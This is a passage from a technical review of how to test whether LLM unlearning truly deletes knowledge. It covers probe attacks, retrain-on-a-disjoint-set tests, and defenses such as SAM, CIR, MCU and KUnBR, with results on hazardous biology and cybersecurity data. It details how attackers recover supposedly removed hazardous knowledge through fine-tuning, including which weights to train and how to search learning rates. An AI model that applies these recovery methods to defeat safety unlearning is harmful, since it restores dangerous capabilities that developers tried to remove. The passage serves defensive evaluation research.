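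PGA aligned only the last token's hidden state, so an attacker could instead probe the average over all the tokens. When the researchers aligned these averages in Pythia-70M, a new linear probe's score fell to between 55% and 57% at layers 3 to 5. But the best nonlinear probes still scored 70% to 79% at those layers and 93% at the last layer. With so few passages, some of these scores could be luck. Still, the results would worry a developer who uses PARS, because protection against one kind of probe carried over only partly to others.

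The evidence that the method does little damage is also weak. Pythia-70M's scores on five standard benchmarks changed by at most 2.9 points, but the unedited model was already close to guessing on several of them (26.6% on one where chance is 25%), so there was little accuracy to lose. These runs also involved no training and instead removed the probe's directions while the model was in use.

Rupa and Andy also tried to restore the secret by training the tiny model on it directly. The secret's probability rose above 90% again after one to three steps, depending on which weights they had edited. They conclude that the secret had never been removed. But they don't report how many steps a model that had never been taught the secret would need to learn it, and by their count even the unedited model took two. When they trained on related text that didn't contain the secret, its probability stayed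 below 0.3% for all 50 steps. These tests used edits that only suppressed the output. They report no relearning test on a model treated with PGA.

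## Retraining on related facts as a test of deletion

When an unlearned model answers correctly after further training, the training may have uncovered knowledge still in the weights or taught the answer afresh. The relearning results for PARS and for Rupa and Andy's single secrets don't show which happened. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that can distinguish the two by training the model on some of the deleted facts and scoring it only on the others.

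### How the test works

Deeb and Roger start from a strict definition of removal. The World Health Organization dates from 1948. If it dated from 1949 instead, a model that had learned this and then unlearned it should end up with the same weights, apart from random variation in training. In other words, the mutual information between the unlearned weights and the answer should be zero. Nobody can calculate this for billions of weights, so the researchers estimate it in four steps:

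1. Collect facts that the model knows, none of which helps anyone guess another, and split them at random into two sets, T and V.
2. Unlearn all of them.
3. Fine-tune the unlearned model on T.
4. Ask the model about V.

Retraining on T (RTT) trains the model on one set of the unlearned facts, T, and then tests it on another, V. The training never includes the answers in V, so if the model can give them afterward, they must still have been in the weights. Retraining can recover them because the unlearning treated both sets alike. If the unlearning gave the model a general tendency to withhold facts of this kind, training on T can remove that tendency for V as well.

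Suppose we try to delete the birth years of 100 unrelated people from a model. We then retrain it on 80 of those years and ask about the other 20, with four options per question. If the years are gone, the model should get about 5 of the 20 right by guessing. If it gets 18 right, most of the 20 years were still in the model. In both cases it would soon answer all 80 training questions correctly, so retraining on a deleted fact and then asking for that same fact tells us little about whether the deletion worked.

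Suppose that the 100 people were classmates, all born in 1974. A model that had never heard of them would learn the pattern from the first 80 and get the other 20 right. A similar problem arose in one of the sports experiments by Guo, Syed and colleagues, where relearning restored 100% accuracy whichever weights they had edited. They had expected this because the facts weren't independent, and they didn't treat the result as valid.

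### What came back

Deeb and Roger used four sets of facts, each with 628 questions in T and 157 in V:

- Years, about when events of the 20th century happened
- MMLU, divided into subject areas with little in common, so that T and V cover different subjects
- WMDP-Deduped, which keeps only 785 of WMDP's 3,260 biology and cybersecurity questions, to avoid overlap
- Random Birthdays, with invented people whose birth years the model first had to learn by fine-tuning

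They tested gradient difference, RMU, and a third method that trains the model on wrong answers, mainly on Llama-3-8B. They used plain sentences to unlearn the facts, but multiple-choice questions to retrain and test the model. In the main comparison, they allowed unlearning to reduce the model's accuracy on material it was supposed to keep by at most 5%.

The recovery rate is the unlearned model's accuracy on V after RTT, divided by the original model's accuracy on V after the same training. The original model is trained too because practice with the question format can raise scores by itself. For the facts learned in pretraining, the recovery rate was at least 88% with every method. Weakening the retain objective didn't help much. Even when RMU was strong enough to reduce accuracy on retained material to 25%, the Years facts were still recoverable.

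The recovery rate slightly overstates how much knowledge survived, because guessing gets some answers right. If the original model scores 65% and guessing scores 25%, guessing alone gives a recovery rate of 38%. A rate of 88% would then mean an accuracy of 57%, which still recovers about 80% of the original model's lead over guessing.

On Random Birthdays, however, the recovery rate stayed high for RMU but fell below 35% for the other two methods. To find out what a model without the knowledge would score, Deeb and Roger ran RTT on a Llama that had never learned the birthdays. Its best accuracy was 31.2%, probably because of luck rather than leakage between the facts. They tried six learning rates and scored the model after each of six passes through the data, which gave 36 scores. The best of 36 independent guessers on 157 questions would average about 32%.

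So facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, which is a reason for caution about every result on TOFU's fictitious authors. However, the evidence comes from one dataset, and the result is sensitive to small changes in it. RTT did recover the information with an earlier version that contained a few duplicate names with different birthdays.

### When a probe and retraining disagree

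A probe leaves the model as it is, while RTT changes it, so each can miss what the other finds.

If an edit stops the model from looking up a fact, the answer may never enter the residual stream, where a probe could detect it. The weights that store the fact could still be intact, and retraining could restore the lookup. Deeb and Roger cite RMU as an example, since probes on RMU models score poorly but jailbreaks and RTT recover the knowledge.

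Retraining can also miss facts that the model still holds, if each fact is hidden in its own way. Deeb and Roger expect RTT to fail if, for example, a method hides different facts in different layers. ROME may be another example. Its correction depends on the subject's key, so retraining on 80 edited facts might teach the model those 80 answers without undoing the corrections for the other 20. A probe at layer 20 could still find all of the facts. Guo, Syed and colleagues also judged relearning too weak a test of their CounterFact edits, where it recovered very little.

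One experiment suggests that RTT can recover facts that have been hidden fairly selectively. Deeb and Roger taught a model the random birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then unlearned some of them by training only the second half, so the stored facts were certain to be intact. The unlearning also had to preserve other birthdays, so it couldn't simply suppress them all. Accuracy was 35% on the unlearned birthdays and 82% on the retained ones, and RTT raised the first figure to 83%. However, the unlearning was a single training run on all the facts at once, not a separate edit for each.

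### Sharpness-aware unlearning

If a little training undoes an unlearning method, one remedy is to simulate that training while unlearning. Fan, Jia and colleagues (2025), in *Towards LLM Unlearning Resilient to Relearning Attacks*, do this with sharpness-aware minimization (SAM), a technique originally meant to help models generalize. Let $\ell_f$ be the forget loss, which is low when the model has forgotten, and $\ell_r$ the retain loss. They minimize

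$$\max_{\lVert\delta\rVert\le\rho}\ell_f(\theta+\delta)+\lambda\,\ell_r(\theta)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights and $\delta$ is the small change to them that most undoes the forgetting. To a first approximation, that change is $\rho\,g/\lVert g\rVert$, where $g$ is the gradient of the forget loss. At each step, the algorithm shifts the weights by this amount, computes the forget gradient there, and applies it to the unshifted weights together with the retain gradient.

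This adds roughly $\rho\lVert g\rVert$ to the forget loss. Suppose two sets of weights both have a forget loss of 1, but the gradient's length $\lVert g\rVert$ is 50 at one and 5 at the other. With $\rho = 0.01$, the value the researchers chose, the losses become 1.5 and 1.05. Training therefore moves toward weights like the second set, where a small change restores less of the knowledge.

Fan and colleagues unlearned hazardous biology in Zephyr-7B, then retrained it on a few texts from the forget set. The table gives accuracy on WMDP's biology questions, where lower is better:

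| Method | Before relearning | 20 texts, one pass | 20 texts, three passes | 60 texts, one pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 26% | 43% | 63% | 63% |
| NPO with SAM | 26% | 30% | 41% | 55% |
| RMU | 34% | 61% | 64% | 64% |
| RMU with SAM | 34% | 58% | 59% | 60% |

SAM makes NPO a good deal more resistant to retraining on 20 texts, but helps much less when there are 60. It hardly helps RMU, perhaps because RMU changes only three layers while the attacker can train every layer. The texts may also have taught the model some of the answers, since nobody separated them from the test questions, which RTT requires. But SAM also helped when the retraining used news stories, mathematics problems or film reviews, which can't have taught the model any biology.

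### Newer methods under the same test

Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, ran RTT on many combinations of methods, with much longer retraining. They also offer an explanation for why relearning works so quickly. MLP outputs vary mostly along a few directions that many texts share, and unlearning mostly changes the outputs along those same directions. In a simplified model of training, the share of a change that relearning reverses after $n$ steps is

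$$1-e^{-c\,\sigma^2 n}$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the variance along that direction and $c$ is a constant. If $c\sigma^2$ is 0.5 for a shared direction, ten steps reverse 99% of the change. If it is 0.005 for a direction specific to a few texts, ten steps reverse 5%.

Two methods try to exploit this. CIR, from Sondej and Yang (2025), *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning*, removes the shared directions from each weight update. MCU, Xiao and colleagues' own method, removes them from the hidden states or MLP outputs before computing the loss. In the table, "MLP Breaking" is an objective that makes MLP outputs perpendicular to their original values. The scores are the average probability that Llama-3.1-8B gives to the right option on V:

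| Method | Years, before RTT | Years, after | Biology, before RTT | Biology, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 68.4 | – | 64.0 | – |
| NPO | 27.9 | 63.4 | 25.9 | 66.7 |
| NPO with SAM | 25.8 | 62.9 | 29.2 | 61.9 |
| RMU | 33.0 | 64.3 | 26.7 | 49.8 |
| RMU with SAM | 34.0 | 65.6 | 27.2 | 49.0 |
| MLP Breaking | 27.0 | 51.5 | 29.9 | 58.8 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR | 32.7 | 39.4 | 22.1 | 29.7 |
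| MLP Breaking with CIR and SAM | 26.6 | 36.9 | 25.9 | 31.4 |
| MLP Breaking with CIR and MCU | 25.9 | 30.9 | 22.8 | 26.4 |

An objective that covers hidden states is not enough by itself to keep deleted facts from returning. On Years, as much knowledge returned after RMU as after NPO, which targets only the output. SAM alone made almost no difference, presumably because long retraining moves the weights far outside the small neighbourhood it protects. Combining SAM with CIR sometimes helped, and on cybersecurity questions the combination beat MCU (28.5 versus 31.6 after RTT).

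The last row is the best evidence so far that unlearning can withstand this test, and the model lost little general knowledge (MMLU fell from 65.1 to about 64). But V contains only about 29 biology questions, so differences of a few points mean little. Xiao and colleagues also chose the number of directions to remove partly by looking at accuracy after relearning, so MCU was partly tuned against RTT. A different attack, which trains the unlearned model to reproduce the original's MLP activations on T, did no better against CIR with MCU. On cybersecurity, it raised the score only from 25.8 to 28.7, compared with 25.2 to 58.6 after plain gradient ascent.

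*Beyond Superficial Forgetting* (Guo, Wen and colleagues, 2025) introduces KUnBR, which changes the weights of several layers block by block. After an ordinary round of unlearning, KUnBR takes a block of layers where the forget loss has large gradients, puts it into the original model, and trains only that block to forget. The surrounding layers are the original ones and stay frozen, so they can't mask what the block still contains. KUnBR then returns the block to the unlearned model. On Years, RTT raised accuracy from 25.9% to 36.0% after KUnBR, and from the same starting level to 68.3% after gradient difference, which is higher than the original Llama's 63.2%. Gradient difference also left 80.2% of the random birthdays recoverable in this study, far more than Deeb and Roger found, though it had hidden them much less well before retraining.

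Nobody appears to have run RTT on ROME with the Max-Entropy or Head Projection objective. Work on ordinary edits suggests these deletions could be fragile. Cheng, Youssef and colleagues (2025), in *Can Fine-Tuning Erase Edits?*, fine-tuned edited models on unrelated reasoning questions. After 10,000 MEMIT edits to GPT-J, training with LoRA lowered the success rate of the edits by 30 points on zsRE and 5 on CounterFact. On CounterFact, a lost edit means the model again rates the true answer as more likely than the false one, but on zsRE the model may give a third answer. *Retention analysis of edited knowledge after fine-tuning* (2025) reports that ROME and MEMIT edits fade during such training while the model's original knowledge stays fairly stable. A deletion that only covers up the old answer could therefore wear off when a customer fine-tunes the model for another purpose.

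### Choosing the settings

Deeb and Roger's set sizes are a reasonable guide for a large forget set. Two runs with 157 test questions each give a margin of error of at most 5.5 points. Someone deleting a single address has no set T of other deleted facts to retrain on. They could use the same method to delete a few hundred other facts of the same kind from a copy of the model, then run the test on those. The result would show how well the method deletes facts of that kind, which is only indirect evidence about whether the address was deleted.

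The attacker should be free to train every weight. The attacker should also try training only some of them, because Cheng and colleagues found that training only the layers the edit had not touched erased more edits than training all the layers. The learning rate needs a thorough search. Deeb and Roger tried six rates, from 0.0000001 to 0.0000032, and a wider search also defeated RepNoise, a method designed to make fine-tuning harder. Of the loss functions Deeb and Roger tried, the best at recovering facts covered the whole question, the answer's letter and the answer itself.

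Researchers agree less about when to stop retraining. Six passes through T were enough to show that the methods of 2024 hadn't deleted the facts, while Xiao and colleagues used 100 passes for WMDP and 30 for Years. Both teams report the best score reached during retraining, since an attacker could stop there, and Xiao and colleagues first average scores over neighbouring passes to reduce the effect of luck. Because T and V are independent, long training shouldn't teach the model the answers in V. The main risk of a short test is that slow recovery will be mistaken for deletion. Whatever the stopping rule, the original model and, if one exists, a model that never learned the facts should be retrained and scored in the same way.

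If a model scores low after retraining, its general ability should also be checked. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), three versions of Llama-3.1-8B that unlearning had wrecked regained at most 1.2 points of the unwanted knowledge, because they stayed broken. Retraining a wrecked version of Zephyr-7B raised its general accuracy from 26% to 55% and also restored 16.5 points of the unwanted knowledge.
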